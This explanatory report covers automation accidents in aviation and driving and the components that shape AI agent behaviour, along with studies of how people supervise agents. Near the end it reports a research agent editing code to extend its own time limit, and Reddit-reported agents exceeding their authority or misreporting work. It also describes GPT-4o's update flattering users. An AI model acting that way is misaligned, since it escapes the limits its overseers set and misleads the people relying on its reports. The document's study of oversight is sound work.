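The NTSB's account covers three flights with faulty sensor readings. The first two were on the same aircraft, with different crews:

| Flight | Sensor disagreement | What the pilots did | Outcome |
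|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° | Used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 automatic inputs with their trim switches | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Used the cutout switches, then apparently turned them back on | Crashed, killing 157 |

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and mechanics were supposed to check it after installing it.

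Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training before the first accident. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators listed design errors and a lack of information about handling such failures among the causes. Their final report listed nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

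MCAS does not work with the flaps extended, but the crew of Lion Air 610 did not have this information. After the second automatic input, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS inactive. When they retracted the flaps, the inputs started again. If they had known the rule, they could have left the flaps out and returned to the airport.

The crew of the previous flight had no better explanation of MCAS, but they noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself. The problem stopped when the captain used the cutout switches. It returned when he switched the motor back on, so he cut it off again. He now knew how to stop the problem but not what caused it. After landing, he reported the speed and altitude warnings and a pressure warning light to an engineer. The Indonesian final report criticised the crew for not recording the stabilizer problem, because the next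 crew then had no record of it.

### What the second crew knew

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described repeated nose-down movements caused by a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to turn the cutout switches off and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

The Ethiopian crew therefore had access to information that the Lion Air crews lacked, and they correctly identified what to disconnect. Their cockpit recording shows that they discussed the cutout switches after the second automatic input, and the flight data suggest they then used them.

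The stabilizer was still too far nose-down, however, because the captain had countered the second input but only partly reversed the first. With the motor disconnected, he had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. According to the preliminary Ethiopian report, the first officer tried to trim by hand but said it was not working. The aircraft was flying fast, which increases the force needed to turn the trim wheel.

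The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric trim switches about 32 seconds before impact. This could happen only if someone had reconnected the motor. Reconnecting it also allowed MCAS to act, and five seconds after the pilots' inputs, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for the last time.

Stopping the automation did not undo what it had already done, just as disconnecting the autopilots at Nagoya had not returned the stabilizer to its normal position. To use the cutout switches safely, the crew also needed to know to rebalance the aircraft first, while their electric trim still worked.

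### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered the danger of MCAS acting when it should not. The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would easily recognise the problem, counter it with the normal controls and immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the forces on the control column. It also assumed they would then follow the procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", in which the stabilizer moves when nobody has commanded it. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

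Boeing had pilots fly a simulator while engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose going down. Based partly on these tests, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

But the tests did not include the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On both accident flights, that reading also set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's, and warnings about the disagreement appeared. Pilots had to deal with all this before MCAS first moved the stabilizer. The simulator tests and the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included none of these effects.

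The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings could affect pilots' responses. In Leveson's terms, Boeing was a controller with an incomplete model of the process, because its model left out the warnings' effect on the pilots. The tests checked whether pilots could handle a moving stabilizer, but real crews first had to work out which of several apparent problems mattered most.

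The movement may also have been hard to recognise. Boeing had assessed that pilots would identify a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but on the accident flights the movement stopped after about ten seconds, or when the pilots trimmed against it, and then started again. A crew could easily think their last correction had solved the problem.

The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not test how crews would have responded to fewer warnings. Its report shows that Boeing left the warnings out of its assessment, but not how much they contributed to either crash.

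### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS as the most probable cause. US and French investigators agreed that MCAS contributed but thought the report included too little about the crew.

The NTSB said in its published comments that the probable cause should include the pilots' inadequate use of electric trim and their handling of thrust. It also thought the airline had failed to prepare its crews to follow the instructions issued after the Lion Air crash. According to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*, the NTSB later said the Ethiopian bureau had made substantive changes to its report after the NTSB reviewed it.

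France's accident investigation agency, the BEA (2023), concentrated on the time between the damage to the sensor and the first MCAS input. It thought an analysis of the crew's performance in this period would offer lessons beyond MCAS. FlightGlobal lists the actions it wanted the Ethiopian investigators to explain:

- The crew did not follow the checklists.
- They used the autopilot when the procedures said not to.
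- They did not reduce thrust.
- They did not use electric trim enough to relieve the forces on the column.

These criticisms matter because the high thrust contributed to the speed that made hand trimming difficult. The BEA's title for the accident lists "inappropriate actions by the crew" before the activation of MCAS. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says that design and certification mistakes led to the disaster, but that some people involved in the investigation thought the crew's performance played an even greater role.

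The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian bureau blamed an electrical fault, while the American and French agencies thought a foreign object had hit it. None of the agencies was entirely independent of the dispute. The Ethiopian state owns the airline, and the American agency, the NTSB, represented the country that designed and certified the aircraft.

Both sides could be right about the main events. The crew did not do what the procedures required, and Boeing had relied on pilots to follow them without testing whether they would under these conditions. The BEA itself asked for an analysis of why the crew acted as they did, including the role of their training and experience. A simulator test with ordinary crews and the full set of warnings could have shown whether this crew's difficulties were unusual.

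### Scandinavian Airlines 751

On 27 December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and damaged both engines. According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's 1993 report, the right engine began to surge about 25 seconds into the flight. In a surge, the airflow through an engine breaks down, causing bangs and vibration. Reducing thrust can stop a surge.

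The captain reduced thrust a little, but a function called Automatic Thrust Restoration increased it again. The manufacturer had included it to restore power if an engine failed during certain takeoffs. Nobody at the airline knew about the function, so the pilots had no reason to expect it. The surging continued, and both engines failed about 50 seconds after the first surge. The aircraft broke apart when it landed in a field, but all 129 people on board survived.

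The thrust function is the clearest example of an unknown force, because the whole airline had missed it. But the Swedish board found that the main cause of the accident was the airline's failure to make sure the ice was removed. It listed the thrust function as a contributing cause, along with the pilots' lack of training in recognising and stopping surges.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying towards each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, Germany. Both had collision-avoidance systems, which detect nearby aircraft and coordinate with each other to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

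According to the German accident investigation bureau's 2004 report, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, while the 757's system told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, while the 757's crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

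The air traffic controller had no display showing the systems' instructions. The 757's crew radioed that they were descending, but he did not take in the message. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. The instruction to the 757 was an omitted force in his prediction. He presumably knew that such systems existed, but he predicted the aircraft's paths as if neither system was acting.

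Omission is a weaker explanation for the Tupolev crew's actions, because they heard both instructions and discussed the conflict. They may not have considered that the other aircraft's system was issuing an instruction to descend, but they also had to decide which instruction to follow. The two controllers' roles overlapped, and the German investigators found that the international and airline rules on which had priority were incomplete and partly contradictory.

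### Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee was supposed to supervise it. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. It had not been designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

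The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled that system whenever Uber's software was driving, partly to keep the two from interfering with each other. Uber had also programmed its software to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. With the Volvo system disabled, Uber relied on the supervisor to act if its software could not avoid a collision.

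The supervisor was looking at her phone for much of the drive and looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber's weak safety assessment and supervision of its operators. If she expected the Volvo's automatic braking to engage, she was relying on a function that was unavailable. But she could have seen Herzberg and braked without knowing anything about either system.

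### Where the omission explanation is weak

The table shows the most likely omission in each case. The pilots died in four of the six accidents, so what they knew or expected is partly guesswork.

| Case | Force | Its controller | Likely omission | Available feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya | Stabilizer moving nose-up | Autopilot, with rules set by Airbus | Unknown, not brought to mind or believed inactive | Mode display, heavy column, trim indicators outside the normal view |
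| Lion Air 610 | Stabilizer moving nose-down | MCAS, with rules set by Boeing | Unknown | Turning trim wheel and heavy column, among several other warnings |
| Ethiopian 302 | Stabilizer moving nose-down | MCAS, with rules set by Boeing | Probably none after the crew used the cutout switches | As above, plus written instructions |
| Scandinavian 751 | Increased thrust | Automatic thrust function, with rules set by the manufacturer | Unknown | Engine instruments, during severe vibration |
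| Überlingen | Instruction to the 757 to descend | Collision-avoidance system | Known to the air traffic controller but not brought to mind | One radio message, which he missed |
| Tempe | Volvo's emergency braking | Uber, which had disabled it | Possibly counted on but absent | View of the road, but no useful warning from the car |

The three 737 MAX flights show that knowing about a force acting on the aircraft is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe outcome. One crew landed without an explanation of MCAS, and another crashed after finding the right switches. The flights also differed in the size of the sensor error and the aircraft's speed, among other things, so they can't show how much an explanation would have helped the crew of Lion Air 610.

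The hindsight objection is weakest for Scandinavian 751 and Lion Air 610. In both cases, the pilots' training and manuals had left out the automatic function involved before the flight, so the evidence for the gap in their knowledge does not depend on the crash. For Nagoya, the written evidence is mixed, because the manual contained a warning and the first officer's training record suggests that someone had shown him the danger.

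## What shapes an AI agent's behaviour, and who controls each part?

The user of an AI agent writes only part of the text the agent works from. Other people and companies write the rest, and they can often change it without telling the user.

The core of an agent is a language model, which takes in text and generates more text. The model can't open a file or recall an earlier conversation by itself. The harness, the software around the model, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and enforces its permissions.

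### One request through a coding agent

Most commercial coding agents are closed products, but *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an open-source agent, OpenDev, in enough detail to follow a request through it. Suppose a developer who looks after a bakery's website types, "Customers see the wrong collection date. Fix it, but don't change the database."

1. Before the developer types anything, the harness assembles a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model's developer or deployer writes and usually doesn't show to users. OpenDev builds its system prompt from separate sections and loads some only when they are relevant.
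2. The harness adds the developer's message. If the two conflict, the system prompt takes precedence, according to Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*
3. It also adds stored memory, such as a note from an earlier session that the bakery closes on Mondays.
4. A router may choose which model receives all this. OpenDev's users make the choice themselves and can assign different models to different kinds of work. A commercial provider may also run a safety classifier, a program that checks requests or replies for forbidden content and can block them.
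5. The model generates a tool call, which is a written request to the harness. Here it asks to open the file that calculates collection dates.
6. The harness checks whether the agent has permission. In OpenDev, the user can choose manual, semi-automatic or automatic approval, and a permission saved earlier can let an action through without a new question.
7. The tool runs, and the harness adds the result to the model's input. The file contains a comment from a previous programmer: "Dates come from the database. Correct them there." This retrieved text now sits in the same input as the developer's instruction, and contradicts it.
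8. The agent may hand part of the work to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own instructions and a limited set of tools. OpenDev's sub-agents start without the conversation so far. The ban on changing the database reaches a sub-agent only if the main agent repeats it.
9. When the input nears the maximum length the model can take, the harness summarises or drops older text. This is context compaction, and a careless summary could leave out the ban.
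10. The model receives the updated input and generates the next tool call. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or someone stops it.

An instruction can also lose influence while it is still in the input. Bui calls this "instruction fade-out" and counters it by having the harness insert reminders during long sessions. The user doesn't write these reminders either.

### Who controls each component

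In this example, control is split among the model developer, which trains the model; the deployer, which builds a product around it; the user; the tool providers; and whoever wrote the text the agent retrieves. One company can be both model developer and deployer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. The table shows the usual arrangement, which varies between products.

| Component | What it can change | Who controls it | Can it change during a task? | What the user can usually see |
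|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | All the text the agent generates, including tool calls | Model developer | Yes, if a router or deployer switches models | A product name, sometimes a version |
| Router | Which model answers | Deployer, sometimes the user | Yes, with each message | Often nothing |
| System prompt | Role, tone, priorities and limits | Model developer or deployer | Yes, if the harness adds sections or reminders | Usually nothing |
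| User's instruction | The goal and the user's own limits | User | Yes, if the user adds to it or compaction shortens it | The text they typed |
| Stored memory | Facts and preferences from earlier sessions | User, under the deployer's rules | Yes | Saved notes, in some products |
| Retrieved text | Facts, and any instructions it contains | Its author | Yes, with each new page or file | The source, and the text if they open it |
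| Tools | What the agent can do, and what results it gets | Tool provider, with the deployer or user choosing the tools | Yes | The tool's name, often its results |
| Permission rules | Which actions run, wait for approval or fail | Deployer and user | Yes | Requests for approval |
| Safety classifier | Which requests and replies get through | Model developer or deployer | Yes | A refusal, often without the reason |
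| Sub-agents | How the agent does part of the task | Deployer or user, with the main agent setting the task | Yes | A short report of the result |
| Context compaction | Which earlier text the model still receives | Deployer | Yes | Perhaps a notice, rarely the full summary |

Even the user's power to intervene depends partly on the deployer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five user roles, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who only watches. They argue that developers can choose among these roles for the same model with the same tools.

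System prompts are especially easy to change because a company can edit one at any time without retraining the model. Neumann and colleagues found that within a few months, Anthropic's prompts for its Claude models went from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content. Outsiders could see this change because Anthropic had published the prompts, but most providers keep theirs confidential.

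### A new model under the same name

In several documented cases, an AI system's behaviour changed while users kept making the same kinds of requests. Some of these systems were chatbots, but they had many of the same components as an agent.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

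In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem to training. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Restoring the old model ended the episode, which supports OpenAI's view that the update was responsible but doesn't show how much each change contributed.

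As a quicker remedy, OpenAI first edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users dealt with at least three combinations of model and system prompt, all called GPT-4o.

### Faults between the user and the model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router called an autoswitcher to choose the model for each message. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the autoswitcher had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). His statement did not explain why the router had failed. People who judged GPT-5 during the outage were partly judging the effects of that failure. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI also promised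 to make it clearer which model was answering.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives much more detail about faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the number of misdirected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

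The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third affected how the system chose each next token (a word or piece of a word). In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. In August, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed another bug that nobody knew the workaround had been hiding. Similarly, an automatic controller can cancel a disturbance without detecting it.

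Although Anthropic controlled the servers, it needed weeks to find the causes. Its standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The third fault appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could succeed once and then fail.

### Which part of Grok was at fault?

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Accounts of the cause differ:

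- xAI's statement the next day, which CBS News quoted, mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved".
- The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* blames a faulty system prompt.
- Neumann and colleagues attribute the behaviour to "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt.

After investigating, xAI instead blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which it called "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). According to the longer statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update began adding old instructions to Grok's input at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. xAI said it tested the instructions and identified the ones responsible. They told Grok not to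 be afraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. When a thread contained hateful posts, Grok's replies tended to continue in the same tone. The update was live for about 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

The fault was therefore in the code that assembled Grok's instructions. "Faulty system prompt" fairly describes what the model received, but not how the instructions got there. xAI also said its other services using Grok models were unaffected, which fits its claim that the model had not changed. xAI did not mention unauthorised changes in its July explanation. That phrase may come from a separate incident in May, after which, Newsday reported, xAI said its code review had been "circumvented".

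A week later, the nickname "MechaHitler" reappeared for a different reason. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said that Grok 4, a newer model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found a viral meme about the nickname. This time retrieved text shaped the behaviour, and the people who had spread the meme controlled that text. xAI then changed the system prompt to discourage such searches.

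### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the models.

| Period in 2026 | What changed | What users could see |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model works before answering, went from high to medium | A notice, and a setting they could change back |
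| 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted all but the latest block of the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt set word limits for the agent's messages | The effect on its work |

Of the three, the bug most resembles the compaction step in the bakery example. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, to save time and money when a user returned to a session. But the deletion continued, so the agent kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits.

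The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface weren't affected. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug in many of Anthropic's own tests. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it removed lines of the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests.

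### One model in two harnesses

These cases show that components outside the model matter, but not how much. Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 measured the effect on one kind of task. The tests used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI system must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

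The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write, which have to contain whatever it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also compacts long conversations.

The two best scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

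| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 35.9 percentage points and reduced the cost of the test from about $26,100 to $17,300. ARC Prize changed two things at once, so it's unclear from the scores whether the preserved reasoning or the compaction helped more.

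A score reported without its harness is easy to misread. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored at most 62.7%. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

### Why behaviour does not divide into shares

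An agent's behaviour can be clearly divided into percentages from the model, the prompt and the harness only if each component adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. Astra's scores are an example where this condition does not hold.

Raising the effort from low to max added 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. Suppose someone makes both changes, starting from low effort in the Standard harness. The score rises by 81.1 points, from 17.5% to 98.6%, but the credit for each change depends on which comes first:

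| Order of changes | Points credited to effort | Points credited to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Effort first, then harness | 45.2 | 35.9 |
| Harness first, then effort | 0.6 | 80.5 |

Effort gets more than half the credit in one order and almost none in the other. Averaging the two gives 22.9 points for effort and 58.2 for the harness. The average divides credit fairly but predicts poorly, since the gain from effort wasn't close to 22.9 points in either harness. Part of the reason is that scores can't exceed 100%, so effort had little left to improve in the Provider Adapter. Effort might matter more there on harder games.

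Grok's behaviour is even harder to attribute to separate parts. xAI's tests suggest that the old instructions were necessary for it. But the instructions told Grok to match the tone of other posts, so the result also depended on what X users had written and on how xAI had trained the model to respond to such instructions. A model trained differently might have refused. It is reasonable to call the instructions the root cause because they were what had changed, even though they weren't the only cause.

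Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, propose locating the source of a behaviour by varying the agent's prompt, role, goals and other conditions. If the behaviour persists, its source is probably the model's foundations, such as its architecture or what it learned in training. If the behaviour changes, the source is more likely to be the conditions. They also allow for interactions between foundations and conditions.

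The GPT-4o case shows how this rule could mislead, since changing one component can suppress a behaviour that another produced. OpenAI reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt, so someone applying the rule would attribute the flattery to the prompt, but according to OpenAI it came from training.

It is more useful to ask what would happen if one component changed and the others stayed the same. Anthropic could test this for its system prompt by removing one line at a time. The bakery's developer can reword the request and perhaps switch models or turn off memory, but usually can't remove a line from a hidden system prompt or restore text that compaction dropped.

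## What do people who use and supervise AI agents leave out?

Users rarely see the system prompt, the router or the servers between them and a model, but they could still know that these components exist and take them into account. Two studies of chatbot users provide direct evidence on whether they do. Research on agents at work provides more evidence about what supervisors check than about how they picture the system.

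### A company that nobody drew

In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States to book a New York hotel through two chatbots and then draw where their information went. Google's Gemini searched through its own company's service, Google Hotels, while OpenAI's ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. The researchers supplied the prompts and fake personal details, and stopped each person just before the booking went through.

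They sorted the drawings and explanations into four mental models. The one they call "agent" treats the chatbot as a go-between.

| Mental model | Parts it contains | What it omits or merges | People, for Gemini | People, for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | User, chatbot, chatbot's company | Omits the booking service | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | User, chatbot, chatbot's company, booking service | Keeps all four separate | 4 | 0 |
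| Representation | User, chatbot and company as one, sometimes the booking service | Merges the chatbot with its company | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | User, chatbot, booking service | Omits the chatbot's company | 9 | 21 |

All 21 people left OpenAI out of their drawings of ChatGPT, a large omission since OpenAI trains the model and runs the service. But the task was to trace personal data, not to list what shapes the chatbot's answers, so someone could leave OpenAI out and still know that it decides how ChatGPT behaves.

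People also worried less about ChatGPT, which they pictured more simply than Gemini. Only five had privacy concerns about ChatGPT, while twenty had concerns about Gemini. Wang and colleagues think the Expedia logo in ChatGPT helped reduce concern by showing people that a familiar company would receive their data. Most people overlooked the Google Hotels logo in Gemini or took it for part of Google. The researchers do not think the simpler mental model was more accurate, and they describe all four mental models as incomplete or inaccurate.

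The study links the higher trust in ChatGPT to the simpler mental model, but its table of participants gives a reason to doubt this. Nine people held the "agent" model of both chatbots, so they left out both Google and OpenAI. Eight of the nine had concerns about Gemini, but only three had concerns about ChatGPT. Something other than the type of mental model, such as Google's reputation, probably made the difference. The chatbots also behaved differently, with ChatGPT sending people to Expedia to finish the booking and Gemini appearing to complete it.

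These numbers don't measure how common each model is among chatbot users. The participants volunteered through mailing lists, libraries, Craigslist and an online research panel, and all had used chatbots before. Each of the three groups had only four people, so replacing a few of them could have changed the proportions considerably. Even the unanimous result for ChatGPT comes from a single task with one well-known add-on.

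### Knowing that a system prompt exists

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking people about system prompts. Of these, 43.1% said they had known that system prompts existed, 45% said they had suspected it, and 11.9% had been unaware. The 45% figure is less reliable because asking people whether they suspected something also tells them that it exists. The group may also have known more than most users do, since 44% used AI at least daily.

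About 89% of respondents wanted to know at least something about the prompts, including 21% who said it depended on the situation, such as whether the AI was giving legal or medical advice. Most (73%) also agreed that publishing prompts could create security risks. Opinions differed on how much to show, with 27% preferring the full text and 23% a summary. Respondents most often wanted to see this information at first use, after a system update, or on request in the settings. Showing it after an update matters because someone who had read the old prompt would otherwise keep using it to predict what the AI will do.

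Participants wanted to see the prompt, and about 79% wanted some influence over it, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions. One participant worried about how their changes would affect the quality of the answers.

Neumann and colleagues also suggest that users may attribute behaviour to the model when it comes from the system prompt. This would be a clear case of an omitted force, but the survey didn't test for it. It recorded what people knew and preferred, without asking them to explain an odd reply. A person who knows about system prompts might still blame the model for a refusal, just as a pilot can know about an automatic function and fail to think of it during a flight. One participant did say that unexplained refusals made them curious about the prompt, but the survey was about prompts, so the questions may have brought the prompt to mind.

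### What developers check

Software developers should be among the best-informed supervisors of AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, and twelve of the 17 used agents every day.

The users did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. The researchers think this is because the jobs were small, so the agent finished quickly and there was little to watch.

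The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work, which they did using four shortcuts. The last column of the table below gives an example of what each shortcut could miss.

| What the developer inspected | What the developer inferred | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | The agent worked as planned | The agent departed from the plan |
| Test results | The code is correct | The tests do not cover the fault |
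| Summaries and changes, at a glance | A serious problem would stand out | An error sits in a part that nobody read |
| Work in an unfamiliar language or library | The agent probably knows best | The developer can't recognise the mistake |

Not everyone used these shortcuts all the time. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The researchers did not examine the code, so the interviews can't show how many faults got through.

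Some of the supervisors interviewed knew little about certain components. One developer used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't think their own team chose the model. If a change of model caused a drop in quality, a developer in this position could easily blame their own prompt. Another developer used the default settings and had barely explored the alternatives.

Some developers had noticed the effects of long sessions on their agents. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent had accumulated too much context and began doing things nobody had asked for. Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision and forget it hours later. Both had learned to expect such trouble, which is useful even without an exact explanation. But context compaction, fading instructions and an ordinary model mistake could all look like forgetting, and each may need a different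 response.

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted their reports more when the reports agreed. This check is weaker than it seems if the agents share a component. Two products built on the same model, or two agents reading the same outdated file, can agree because the shared model or file caused the same error in both.

### Confidence in faulty code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what reviewers miss by planting defects in a coding agent's work, so the researchers knew where the faults were. In the experiment, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with the agent. Its code was correct, had a defect that made the project's checks fail, or had a silent defect that they didn't catch. The researchers recorded where people looked, what they typed and clicked, and physiological signals such as heart rate.

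Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed silent defects and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only general checks that had little to do with the task. Others never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, or misinterpreted such evidence when they had it. They had inferred that the work was sound because the result was plausible and the checks passed.

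This resembles what Woods and Sarter found in cockpits, where crews usually discovered a misunderstanding only when the aircraft did something odd. Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts when they interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment. One user started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Another ignored most of what the agent did as long as the result worked. Some people chose not to check because they saw little reason to inspect work of low importance.

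The experiment is good evidence that confident supervisors can fail to detect faults, but only indirect evidence about their mental models of the agent. Participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do or say what was influencing it, and someone could know every component that influences the agent and still overlook a mistake in a line of Python.

### Finding the fault afterwards

The supervisors in *The Oversight Fallacy* had more time and a stronger reason to be suspicious. Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents can do routine research, such as running an analysis or producing a graph. The team examines the agents' outputs and the records of their actions after each run, rather than watching them continuously.

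Some tasks looked complete until the laboratory team reviewed them more closely. Agents had taken shortcuts, misaligned data or relied on a flawed reference, and in some cases the wording of the team's prompt had changed what the task tested. The team caught these problems partly because its job was to find them. A scientist who checked only the finished graph might miss them and assume the agent had used an accepted method.

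The faults have different causes. Some come from what a person gave the agent, such as a flawed reference or a poorly chosen phrase in a prompt, which the person may then have left out when predicting what the agent would do. A shortcut may instead come from how the agent pursues the goal.

Passi and Singh also describe a case between these two. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested an agent for automating scientific research and set a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them run faster. The developers knew about the limit, so they had not omitted it. They may have overestimated how strongly it would constrain the agent, or not considered that the agent could change the code that set it. If they had not considered this, the omitted force would be the agent's permission to edit that file.

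According to Passi and Singh, reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. This agrees with research on pilots and drivers, but they did not measure this effect in their fieldwork. Passi also co-wrote the developer study, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

### Failures that users report

Interviews with a few dozen people can miss many kinds of problems. For wider coverage, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations, such as by exceeding its authority or misreporting what it did.

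An AI classifier identified 4,367 posts with at least one such failure, or 2.7% of the total. On a sample that two researchers also labelled, it was right about 95% of the time but missed about a third of the failures. The 2.7% is not a failure rate, because people choose what to post and nobody knows how many tasks went well.

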